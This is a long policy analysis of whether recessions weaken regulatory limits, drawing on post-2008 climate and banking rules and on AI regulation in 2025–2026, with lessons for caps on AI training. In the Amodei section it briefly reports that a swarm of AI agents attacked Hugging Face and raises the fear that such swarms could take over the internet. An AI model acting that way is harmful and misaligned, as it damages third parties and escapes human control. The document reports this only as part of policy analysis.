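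Australia is a useful check on the argument because it avoided a recession after 2008 and still repealed its carbon price. Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, promised in 2010 not to introduce a carbon tax, then agreed to a carbon price to win the Greens' support for a minority government. Opponents attacked her for breaking the promise (Star Tribune, *Why Australia repealed its carbon tax*). The price took effect in 2012. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the 2013 election and made repeal its first order of business (Crowley 2017, *Up and down with climate politics 2013–2016*). The Senate rejected repeal in July 2014 but passed it later that month.

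Abbott called carbon taxes "job killing" within days of his treasurer boasting of 100,000 new jobs, many in sectors that the carbon price was said to be destroying (Open Forum's *Obituary*). Emissions from electricity had fallen by more than 8% in two years, partly because of the carbon price (Eco-Business' *Obituary*). Legal Planet's *Australia’s repeal of its carbon tax* argues that the tax was easy to blame for rising power bills because it was so simple and visible.

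Australia's example shows that a government can repeal a limit without a recession if voters believe the limit costs them money. Recessions may still make repeal more likely, but a repeal during a recession is weak evidence that the recession caused it.

### Evidence from many countries

*Global Lessons from Climate Change Legislation and Litigation* (Eskander, Fankhauser and Setzer, 2020) examines whether countries pass fewer climate laws when their economies are weak. It scores each country by dividing the share of its climate laws passed when GDP was below its long-run trend by the share of years when GDP was below trend. If GDP was below trend in half of all years but only a quarter of the laws passed in those years, the score is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the economy made no difference.

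Most of the 169 countries scored below 1. Britain scored 0.5, Australia 0.38, the United States 0.32 and Spain 0.27, while France scored 1.02. Yet worldwide climate lawmaking peaked between 2009 and 2014, at more than 120 laws and policies a year. Developing countries contributed to the peak, many by adopting plans for coping with a warmer climate. Some governments also saw green investment as a way to revive their economies.

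This is reasonable evidence that bad times slow new climate laws, but the scores do not account for anything else that changed at the same time, and a year below trend can be much milder than a recession, as Australia's low score shows. The database also keeps only the latest version of each law, so it is poorly suited to counting reversals. Besides Australia's reversal, Eskander and colleagues mention Canada's 2012 repeal of its law implementing the Kyoto climate treaty.

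In an earlier analysis, *The political economy of passing climate change legislation*, Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015) found that left-leaning governments were more inclined than others to pass climate laws in difficult times. They also found that democracies were less likely to pass them just before an election, which fits the theory that voters judge governments mainly by recent growth. Countries with a broad framework law, such as Britain's, tended to pass more climate laws afterward.

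Kruse and colleagues describe an index that measures how strict climate and air-pollution policies are, which a count of laws does not. The index, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, scores 13 kinds of policy from 0 to 6. The average score rose by 8% a year between 2000 and 2010 but by only 1.1% a year in the following decade, and it was flat from 2010 to 2015.

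| Average OECD score | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission and fuel standards | 2.27 | 4.40 | 5.07 |
| Taxes and permits | 0.79 | 1.36 | 1.87 |
| Support for clean technology | 0.85 | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| All policies | 1.30 | 2.78 | 3.09 |

Only support for clean technology fell. It peaked in 2011, after the worst of the recession, when governments were trying to reduce their debts. Countries with higher debt tended to make somewhat larger cuts, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Cheaper wind and solar power also let governments replace fixed payments with auctions, so some of the fall reflects better policy.

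Standards, taxes and permits kept getting stricter, but more slowly. The average of the standards score and the taxes-and-permits score rose 1.35 points between 2000 and 2010 and 0.59 points in the next decade. Standards were already close to the maximum score of 6, so they had less room to rise. Because the index uses the market price of permits, the collapse of permit prices in Europe also made policy look weaker even where governments had not changed any rules.

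### Quieter kinds of weakening

*EU environmental policy in times of crisis* (Burns, Eckersley and Tobin, 2019) scored the content of 68 environmental proposals from 2004 to 2014 on a scale from 1 (weakens existing rules) to 5 (highly ambitious). The average fell from 3.00 before mid-2009 to 2.34 afterward, and the number of proposals that weakened existing rules rose from two to six. A proposal on engine emissions cited the cost to industry as a reason for relaxing the rules.

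Burns and colleagues found little deliberate dismantling of existing laws. Most of the officials and campaigners they interviewed thought the crisis had contributed to the decline, but they also blamed preferences for deregulation that predated the crisis, the arrival of poorer member states, and existing EU laws that already covered most environmental problems. On average, the European Parliament and national governments made the already weakened proposals slightly stricter.

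Burns and Tobin (2019) scored 57 EU climate measures on a similar scale in *Crisis, Climate Change and Comitology*. The EU adopted an average of 4.41 measures a year during the crisis, up from 2.45 before it, but their average score fell from 3.11 to 2.31. About a quarter of this fall comes from a shift toward technical measures, which usually score lower. The rest remains when technical measures and ordinary laws are compared separately.

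Four of the 57 measures weakened existing policy, all four during the crisis. Three were technical acts that the Commission adopted with committees of national experts. One of these gave Denmark five million extra free permits. The fourth measure, an ordinary law, delayed bringing flights from outside the EU into the carbon market. None of the four would have been major news, and they resemble the "quiet politics" in which companies do best.

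Four measures are too few to establish a trend, and the scores depend on the researchers' judgment, but the main pattern matches the one in the larger studies. After 2008 governments adopted fewer ambitious new rules, and after 2011 they reduced their support for clean technology, but most existing limits stayed in force.

### Lessons for AI limits

A limit on AI that is already law when a recession begins is probably more likely to survive than a bill still waiting for votes. Waxman-Markey needed votes in Congress during the downturn, while opponents of Britain's Climate Change Act would have needed a majority to repeal it. The agency enforcing an AI limit may be more vulnerable than the limit itself, because governments short of money look for spending to cut. Funding inspections with fees on AI companies could help, although fee income would fall in an AI-led downturn.

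Europe's surplus permits show the risk of letting companies save unused tradable permits. If governments gave AI companies such permits for computing power, a slump in AI would leave the companies with a stockpile to use in the recovery. Permits that expire each year would prevent this. Peter Barnett's proposed cap on each training run also avoids the problem, because a company that skips a large run this year gains no right to do a larger one next year.

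Carbon limits became easier to meet as wind and solar power got cheaper, but a cap on AI training would probably become more expensive over time as the models it blocked became more valuable. An AI limit that survived one recession might therefore still be in danger in the next.

The most important difference is that none of these climate rules restricted the sector supplying most of a country's new investment. Europe's carbon cap covered power plants and factories whose output had fallen, and lifting the cap would have brought back few customers. Australia came closest to an exception, because mining supplied much of its new investment and the carbon price applied to some emissions from mines. But the price did not limit how many mines companies could build, and it did not apply to emissions from exported coal burned abroad.

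The European experience is therefore a fair guide to an AI-led downturn, but a poor one to a recession in which AI is still growing, because no climate limit after 2008 applied to an industry that was growing while the economy shrank.

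## What happened to financial rules after 2008

Governments tightened the rules on banks within two years of the 2008 crash, and most of the loosening came later. If dependence protects an industry, they should have gone easy on banks while the economy was weak, because they thought the rest of the economy needed banks for credit. Governments see today's AI companies as similarly essential, but they did not see power plants that way, so banks are the closer comparison in this respect.

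### The rules of 2010

The US Senate passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest overhaul of American financial rules since the 1930s, by 60 votes to 39 in July 2010, the same month it gave up on capping carbon emissions. Scott Brown, a Republican whose election had hurt the carbon bill's chances, supported Dodd-Frank after negotiators dropped a $19 billion charge on large banks and hedge funds. Both bills came up in the same bad economy, but voters blamed the recession on banks and hardly ever on power plants.

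The Dodd-Frank Act put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. They had to write plans for their own closure and undergo regular stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The act's Volcker rule stopped banks from making most kinds of trades for their own profit. Most standard derivatives had to go through clearing houses, which cover the loss if one side can't pay. Congress also created a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system and a bureau to protect borrowers.

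Basel III, an international agreement among bank regulators from the same year, mainly concerned capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the old rules, a bank with $100 billion of loans (adjusted for their risk) needed only $2 billion of common equity, the strongest kind of capital. Basel III raised this to $7 billion. A new liquidity rule also required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

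Banks had until 2019 to meet the full capital requirement, so regulators could commit to strict rules in a slump and leave much of the cost for later. Governments could phase in a limit on AI the same way, but probably not over eight years, because AI models change too quickly.

Charles Lindblom's theory of business power predicts that governments will offer relief to an industry they need. Banks got relief in the form of money, starting with the $700 billion that Congress authorized in October 2008, but then faced stricter rules. A government that rescued AI companies could also regulate them.

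### When governments loosened them

| Change | Economy at the time | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|
| US JOBS Act, April 2012 | Weak recovery, unemployment of 8.2% | Help young companies raise money and hire |
| Slower start for the Basel liquidity rule, January 2013 | Euro area in recession | Let banks finance the recovery |
| EU withdrawal of its bank-separation proposal, October 2017 | Euro area's fastest growth in ten years | No agreement in sight, and other rules now covered the risk |
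| US banking act, May 2018 | Unemployment of 3.8% | Relief for small and medium-sized banks |
| Easier leverage ratio for the largest US banks, November 2025 | Modest growth, weak hiring | Remove a deterrent to low-risk business |
| Lower US capital requirements, proposed in March 2026 | Growth of 2.5%, weak hiring | Match capital to risk and support lending |
| Changes to US stress tests, September 2026 | Growth of 4.3%, high inflation | More openness, steadier requirements |

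Only the changes of 2012 and 2013 clearly fit the claim that a weak economy weakens rules, and neither undid the main reforms of 2010. The JOBS Act of 2012 excused many newly listed companies, for up to five years, from an outside audit of their financial controls. Congress had introduced the audit requirement in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The 2013 Basel timetable gave banks until 2019, instead of 2015, to meet the full liquidity standard, though they still had to meet 60% of it in 2015.

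In 2014 the European Commission proposed to stop the largest banks from trading for their own profit and to let supervisors split off other risky trading. The Commission was withdrawing the proposal by 2017, but it had been stuck since 2015, when the European Parliament failed to agree on a position while the recovery was still weak. The European case is therefore less clear than the date of the withdrawal suggests.

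Congress passed the American act of 2018 in good economic times, with votes from both parties. The act raised the threshold for automatic strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Its title begins with "Economic Growth", even though growth was already healthy. Lawmakers can use growth to justify lighter rules in any economy. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also lighter rules and weak supervision.

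The latest loosening is still under way. In November 2025, regulators eased the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe they are. They wanted to stop the ratio from discouraging low-risk business such as trading Treasury bonds (Federal Reserve, 2025, *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards*). The change cut capital requirements at the largest banks' parent companies by less than 2%, Markets Media reports. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average stress-test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The largest change, a revision of the Basel capital rules, is not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder,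 2026, *Bowman*).

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes the cut in large banks' capital requirements as modest and notes that capital would stay well above its level before the crisis. Barr (2026) calculates in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that the March proposals and the stress-test changes would together lower the largest banks' requirements for common equity by 4.8%. With the leverage change included, these banks would need 6%, or $60 billion, less of a slightly broader kind of capital.

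Barr also explains why a change to the leverage requirement that looked minor in 2025 matters more now. A bank has to satisfy several capital requirements at once, so it needs enough capital to meet the strictest one. Suppose the leverage ratio requires $95 billion and the risk-based rules require $100 billion. Cutting the leverage requirement to $90 billion does nothing at first. But if regulators later cut the risk-based requirement to $92 billion, the bank needs only $92 billion, when it would have needed $95 billion under the old leverage requirement. Technical changes that each look harmless could weaken an AI limit in the same way.

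In his statement on the 2026 proposals, Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, argued that some rules needed recalibrating almost two decades after the crisis (Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*). Officials did not present the proposals as emergency help for a weak economy, though growth was a supporting argument. The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), a bankers' publication, described them as part of an effort to boost lending. But banks could also spend the money freed up on dividends and share buybacks, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) pointed out.

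Critics saw the poor economic outlook as a reason to keep the rules. Common Dreams' *Trump Admin Readies Big Gift for Wall Street While Waging War* (2026) warned of another financial collapse at a time when war with Iran was raising prices and unsettling the world economy. A downturn can strengthen the case for a safety rule if people believe the rule prevents something worse.

### Booms, busts and short memories

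In *Regulatory Cycles*, the economist Jihad Dagher (2018) looks at ten financial crises and argues that governments habitually loosen financial rules in booms and tighten them after crashes. The earliest is the South Sea Bubble, a British share craze that collapsed in 1720. Parliament banned new joint-stock companies that lacked its approval, then repealed the ban in 1825 under intense lobbying at the height of the next bubble. That bubble burst too, and another round of reforms followed.

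Elections help to explain the pattern. Dagher found that a crisis almost always brings a change of government, usually to a party that has promised to be tougher on bankers. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), a later paper with the same main title, offers a mathematical model of the boom years. In the model, voters cannot easily tell competent politicians from incompetent ones, so competent politicians take risks with regulation to show their ability, even when stricter rules would have been better.

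Dagher chose ten of the most spectacular booms that ended in crashes, so the study cannot show how often governments loosen rules in good times without a crash following. It also relies mostly on historians' accounts, because regulation is hard to measure. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits the pattern least, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions were the reason. But in January 2018, during a stock market boom, the paper correctly described the United States as probably on the verge of deregulation. By the time Dagher summarized the work for ProMarket, the Senate had passed the banking bill that became law that May.

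John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, puts more weight on public attention. Investors are numerous and poorly organized, while the financial industry is small, united and well funded, so the industry usually gets its way. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) argues that a major crisis interrupts this by giving ambitious politicians a reason to organize investors. Rules and enforcement tighten after a crash, then weaken as the public loses interest and the industry keeps lobbying, a cycle Coffee calls the "regulatory sine curve."

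In Coffee's account, rules can weaken without a boom. That view fits the JOBS Act and the Basel delay better than Dagher's theory does, because both came less than five years after the crash, in a poor economy. It also fits what happened after Silicon Valley Bank failed. In July 2023 Barr, then in charge of bank supervision, proposed raising the biggest banks' capital requirements by 19%. He later reduced the increase to 9%, Banking Dive reports, and his successor's version lowers the requirements. A few bank failures did not hold the public's attention for long, though the change of president in 2025 is a simpler explanation for the successor's version.

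The New Republic compares Dagher's cycle to a pendulum, but the rules adopted after 2008 have not been fully reversed. Sixteen years after Dodd-Frank, American banks still have to hold much more capital than they did before the crisis. Supervision may have weakened more than the written rules. Barr says the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, and that happened without a recession to force savings.

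Both theories predict stricter rules after an AI crash. Their predictions are less clear if the rest of the economy shrinks while AI is still booming. Dagher's theory suggests that governments would loosen limits on AI if regulation follows the state of the regulated industry, and tighten them if it follows the state of the whole economy. Finance and the economy rose and fell together in most of his cases, so we can't tell from them which one regulation follows. Under Coffee's theory, the outcome would depend on whether voters were still paying attention to AI while they worried about their own jobs.

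### Rules with built-in relief

Some financial rules are designed to loosen in a downturn, so nobody has to repeal them. Basel III includes a countercyclical capital buffer, an extra requirement of up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-adjusted loans. Regulators raise it when lending grows unusually fast and release it in a downturn.

If a bank with $100 billion of loans must hold 10% in capital plus a 2% buffer, it needs $12 billion. If regulators release the buffer in a recession, the bank can absorb $2 billion of losses without cutting its lending, or use the same $12 billion to support $120 billion of loans. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and had raised it to 2% by July 2023. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release when the pandemic began. Regulators have to impose the buffer during a boom, when, according to Dagher's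 theory, politicians least want to.

The United States used a temporary exemption instead. In 2020 worried customers moved money into banks, which left much of it on deposit at the Federal Reserve. These deposits are almost perfectly safe, but they counted as assets in the leverage ratio. A bank with $50 billion of capital and $1 trillion of assets has a ratio of 5%. Another $100 billion of deposits at the Federal Reserve lowers it to about 4.5%, below the 5% expected of the largest banks, so the bank might have to lend less. On April 1 the Federal Reserve (2020) excluded these deposits and Treasury bonds from the calculation for one year.

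Banks wanted an extension, but on March 19, 2021, the Federal Reserve (2021) confirmed that the exemption would expire as scheduled on March 31. The ABA Banking Journal noted that the worst of the pandemic's economic crisis was over by then. Setting the expiry date in advance helped because the exemption would end unless banks persuaded regulators to extend it. Letting it expire would have been harder in a longer slump. The Federal Reserve also said it might need to redesign the leverage ratio, and regulators permanently eased the ratio four and a half years later.

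A temporary exemption could work for parts of an AI limit. The 2020 relief covered only the safest assets and did not change the required ratio. Similarly, a government could waive fees and paperwork for small training runs during a recession, until a fixed date, while keeping the cap on the largest runs. Companies could also pay inspection fees in advance during a boom to keep inspectors employed when the industry shrinks.

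Releasing the cap itself would be much riskier. Banks build up capital in good years and can safely use some of it in bad ones, but a year without dangerous training runs does not make a large run any safer the next year.

### Preparing for an AI crash

If crashes lead to reform, supporters of AI regulation have a reason to prepare for one. In *After the AI Crash*, a March report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should debate its response to a crash now, because lawmakers in a hurry set aside reforms that take time to design.

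Ramzanali thinks a crash could mostly harm the technology industry, as the dot-com crash did, or could spread through the whole economy, as in 2008, through the industry's lenders and the shares that AI companies own in one another. The argument for expecting a crash is that the industry spends far more than it takes in. JPMorgan analysts estimated that it would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify its investment, while OpenAI and Anthropic took in $13 billion and $4 billion in 2025. That gap has since narrowed. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though the company still made an operating loss.

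The report's proposals for Congress include:

- banning suppliers from buying shares in their own AI customers, if such deals help cause the crash;
- turning abandoned data centers into a public computing service;
- separating companies that make AI models from companies that own data centers, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks from investment banks;
- creating an agency to regulate AI and digital markets;
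- expanding unemployment insurance.

Ramzanali opposes rescuing AI companies, but wants the public to get something in return, such as shares, if Congress pays for a rescue anyway.

The Dodd-Frank Act is the report's main cautionary example. Ramzanali writes that Congress put it together quickly and without much debate, and points out that the largest banks are now bigger than before the crisis. But Congress passed the act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, which is not especially fast. A more serious weakness may be that the act left regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules. They did not finish the Volcker rule until December 2013, when far fewer people were paying attention. Supporters of AI limits might gain more from preparing technical definitions in advance than from a longer list of reforms.

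None of the report's eight main proposals is a limit on training. This may be realistic, because legislators tend to regulate whatever they think caused the last disaster. After the dot-com crash and the Enron scandal, Congress tightened accounting rules and left internet technology alone. After 2008, it regulated lending and trading. If reckless borrowing brought down the AI industry, legislators would probably regulate borrowing. Those rules could slow AI by making data centers harder to finance, but a company with plenty of cash could still train a dangerous model. A crash would be more likely to lead to a cap on training if the new agency had the power to impose one.

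The comparison with 2008 is weakest on blame, because whom voters blame would depend on what caused the recession. In an AI-led downturn, they could easily blame AI companies and their lenders. But if an energy shock caused the recession, AI companies could present themselves as the one industry still investing, and the crisis would give politicians little reason to organize people against them. If a limit on AI caused the downturn, Congress would be more likely to investigate the regulators.

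In a recession that began outside the AI industry, layoffs could turn voters against AI even while AI companies were thriving. Congress could then draw on public anger, as in 2008, but it would lack the power over companies that came with the bank rescue. Unlike the banks, these AI companies would not need public money to survive, and they could spend their profits on fighting new rules.

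## How governments treated AI limits under economic pressure in 2025 and 2026

AI companies won several fights over new rules in 2025 and 2026 without a recession. Governments faced milder economic pressure. Europe had slow growth, Colorado had a budget shortfall, and the White House was counting on the AI buildout to keep growth strong. All three delayed, weakened or rejected a limit on AI, but officials seldom gave economic trouble as the main reason.

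### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. They must assess the risks, keep records and make sure humans can oversee the system. Most of these duties were scheduled to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

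In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of the Digital Omnibus package, started the process of delaying the EU's AI duties. The European Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026). National governments agreed later that month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union published the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on July 24, nine days before most of the duties would have begun. It delays them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products.

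The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made the duties much more expensive to meet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, records that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, two months after companies would have needed it.

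In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause of the AI Act. The Commission refused, then proposed its own delay four months later. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, notes that politicians promoted the Omnibus as "protecting Europe's competitiveness". The missing standards may have let the Commission give companies much of what they wanted without admitting that the rules themselves were too expensive.

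Raposo calls the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks Brussels only gained time. But the delay has a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its maker later significantly changes its design. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) A company that starts selling a hiring program in June 2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the old dates, but can now sell the unchanged program to private employers for years without complying.

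The EU retreated on some AI limits but kept or added others. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stayed on schedule, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)). The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

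The EU therefore delayed rules that would have burdened thousands of European employers and manufacturers, and kept rules that mainly affect a few American companies. This roughly fits the argument from dependence, because Europe has few leading AI developers to lose. A simpler explanation is that providers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, while sellers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

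### Colorado's budget session

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad U.S. state law on AI. It required companies to assess and disclose their use of AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Technology companies objected from the start. The law was due to take effect in February 2026.

In August 2025 Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, called legislators back to close a $750 million budget gap and revisit the state's AI law. Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025) put the gap at $1 billion. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that legislators seemed close to a deal with consumer advocates and the industry on a Sunday night, but it fell apart by Monday morning. Legislators instead delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026, by 48 votes to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate.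 Most of the no votes came from Democrats who opposed the delay.

Polis said the AI law could cost the state up to $6 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. That is less than 1% of the smaller estimate of the budget shortfall, so delaying the law did almost nothing to reduce it. The shortfall mattered mainly because it brought legislators back to the capitol with AI on the agenda. A federal tax law had caused the shortfall, so it was not a sign of recession.

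Lobbying explains more of the delay to Colorado's AI law. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counted more than 150 lobbyists at the session. Consumer groups and the state's union federation warned that a delay would hurt consumers and workers, according to the privacy association IAPP. Representative Brianna Titone withdrew her name as a sponsor of the bill and said the big technology companies did not want any liability. Despite its lobbying, the industry won a delay of only five months.

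Polis had wanted changes long before the budget trouble. When he signed the law in 2024, he invited legislators to revise it, according to LexBlog. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports that he also supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that proposal from a tax bill. The rest of the bill became law and caused Colorado's budget shortfall.

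Colorado then faced legal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called the state's law excessive and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the block because legislators were already rewriting the law.

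Polis signed a much narrower replacement on May 14, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. His office said the bill would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026)). This economic reason fits Charles Lindblom's theory that governments avoid measures that might drive investment away. It has little to do with hard times, because a governor could give the same reason in any year.

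### A testing order that Trump put off

The US government's first big decision of 2026 about frontier models concerned a very mild measure, a White House order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. The White House began work on the order after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan.

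On May 21 Trump postponed the signing while some of the invited executives were still on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called him to object, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

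The timing is strong evidence that lobbying mattered, since officials had spent weeks negotiating the text and many people in Washington thought it was settled. The country's dependence on AI companies cannot explain the result by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI supported testing and lost, though they are at least as important to the AI boom as the companies on the other side. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, also lost. They had signed a letter that week asking Trump to test powerful models and approve them before release.

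The victory was also incomplete, because in June Trump issued a fuller order on AI oversight (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Kahn reports that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model, for reasons of national security and without any general rule. An administration that opposed regulation was willing to limit a leading AI company when it saw a specific danger. The limit cost the company some sales but had no visible effect on the economy, which made it politically easy.

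### Amodei's call and the September accord

In an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development because AI was getting better at building its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth it and asked the government to help with international coordination. Musk, who had helped to stop the testing order in May, also agreed.

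Trump first responded the next day, talking mostly about China. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but called losing the lead to China a threat to national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow development. Neither Johnson nor Jeffries proposed a specific measure. Sacks replied that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it.

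On Monday, as AI shares fell, Trump wrote that people raised these concerns only because the United States was far ahead of every other country, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" This is the clearest economic argument a head of government made against limiting AI in these two years, though even this argument also appealed to rivalry with other countries. Trump also called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

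Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised never to "stifle" AI's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The industry was still divided. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg had played down the danger, but the day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

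A voluntary accord is not AI restraint, because companies can leave it, but it does make later rules easier to write. Companies that have accepted outside reviews in principle will find it harder to call them unworkable. The White House soon put some pressure on companies to accept such reviews. In October it created a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and by early December the task force had given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

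### Where governments became stricter

Data centers brought some local governments a great deal of money, yet many of them resisted new ones. In March 2025 the supervisors of Loudoun County, Virginia, which depends heavily on this money, ended the automatic right to build data centers in certain areas, so each new project there needs the board's approval. The county kept the taxes it already collected, whereas closing existing data centers would have forced it to raise other taxes or cut spending.

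Places with less at stake economically went further in restricting data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year in August 2025. The same month, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a $3.6 billion project, though the developer kept trying to build on the site without the city's help. Superville and Tang report that by September 2026 politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from data centers as residents complained about electricity bills, water and lost farmland. In November voters in several states backed restrictions.

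The industry responded by offering more money. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said that executives at the September lunch had agreed to give more to local schools or help reduce energy costs. He also warned that continued opposition would force data centers overseas. The new offers suggest that promises of tax revenue had not been enough to win communities over.

Some states also passed rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. California, whose budget relies heavily on taxes from technology workers, has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. California's choice suggests that dependence on AI does not rule out regulation but may favor rules that cost developers little.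 Illinois went further than California in July 2026 and required independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

Congress moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Amodei's essay, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a bill to require a "kill switch". None of these had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

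By December 4, three more detailed proposals were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
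- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government testers inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or how much computing and other input goes into frontier models.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the training cap that Peter Barnett proposes, and would worry investors the most. Under the same clause, a regulator could set a limit too high to affect anyone or one strict enough to stop large training runs. The Act's economic cost would therefore depend on decisions that Congress would leave to officials.

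### Separating the reasons

The table covers the decisions in which governments delayed, weakened or rejected a limit.

| Decision | Limit at stake | Official reason | Who lobbied | Economy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Omnibus, proposed November 2025 | Duties for high-risk AI | Late standards and authorities, higher costs | European companies, for a delay | Slow growth | Delay of 12 to 16 months |
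| Colorado, August 2025 | Duties for AI in jobs, loans and housing | More time to revise the law, cost to the state | Technology companies, against consumer groups and unions | National growth, state budget short | Delay of five months |
| Colorado, May 2026 | Same law | Innovation and entrepreneurship | xAI and the Justice Department, in court | Modest growth, weak hiring | Narrower law from 2027 |
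| US testing order, May 2026 | Voluntary tests before release | Lead over China | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg against, Anthropic and OpenAI in favor | Modest growth, weak hiring | Postponed, with a different order in June |
| US response to Amodei, September 2026 | Slower AI development | Lead over China, AI's value to the country | Amodei, Altman and Musk for slowing down, Huang and Zuckerberg less worried | Strong growth, high inflation | No slowdown, voluntary accord |

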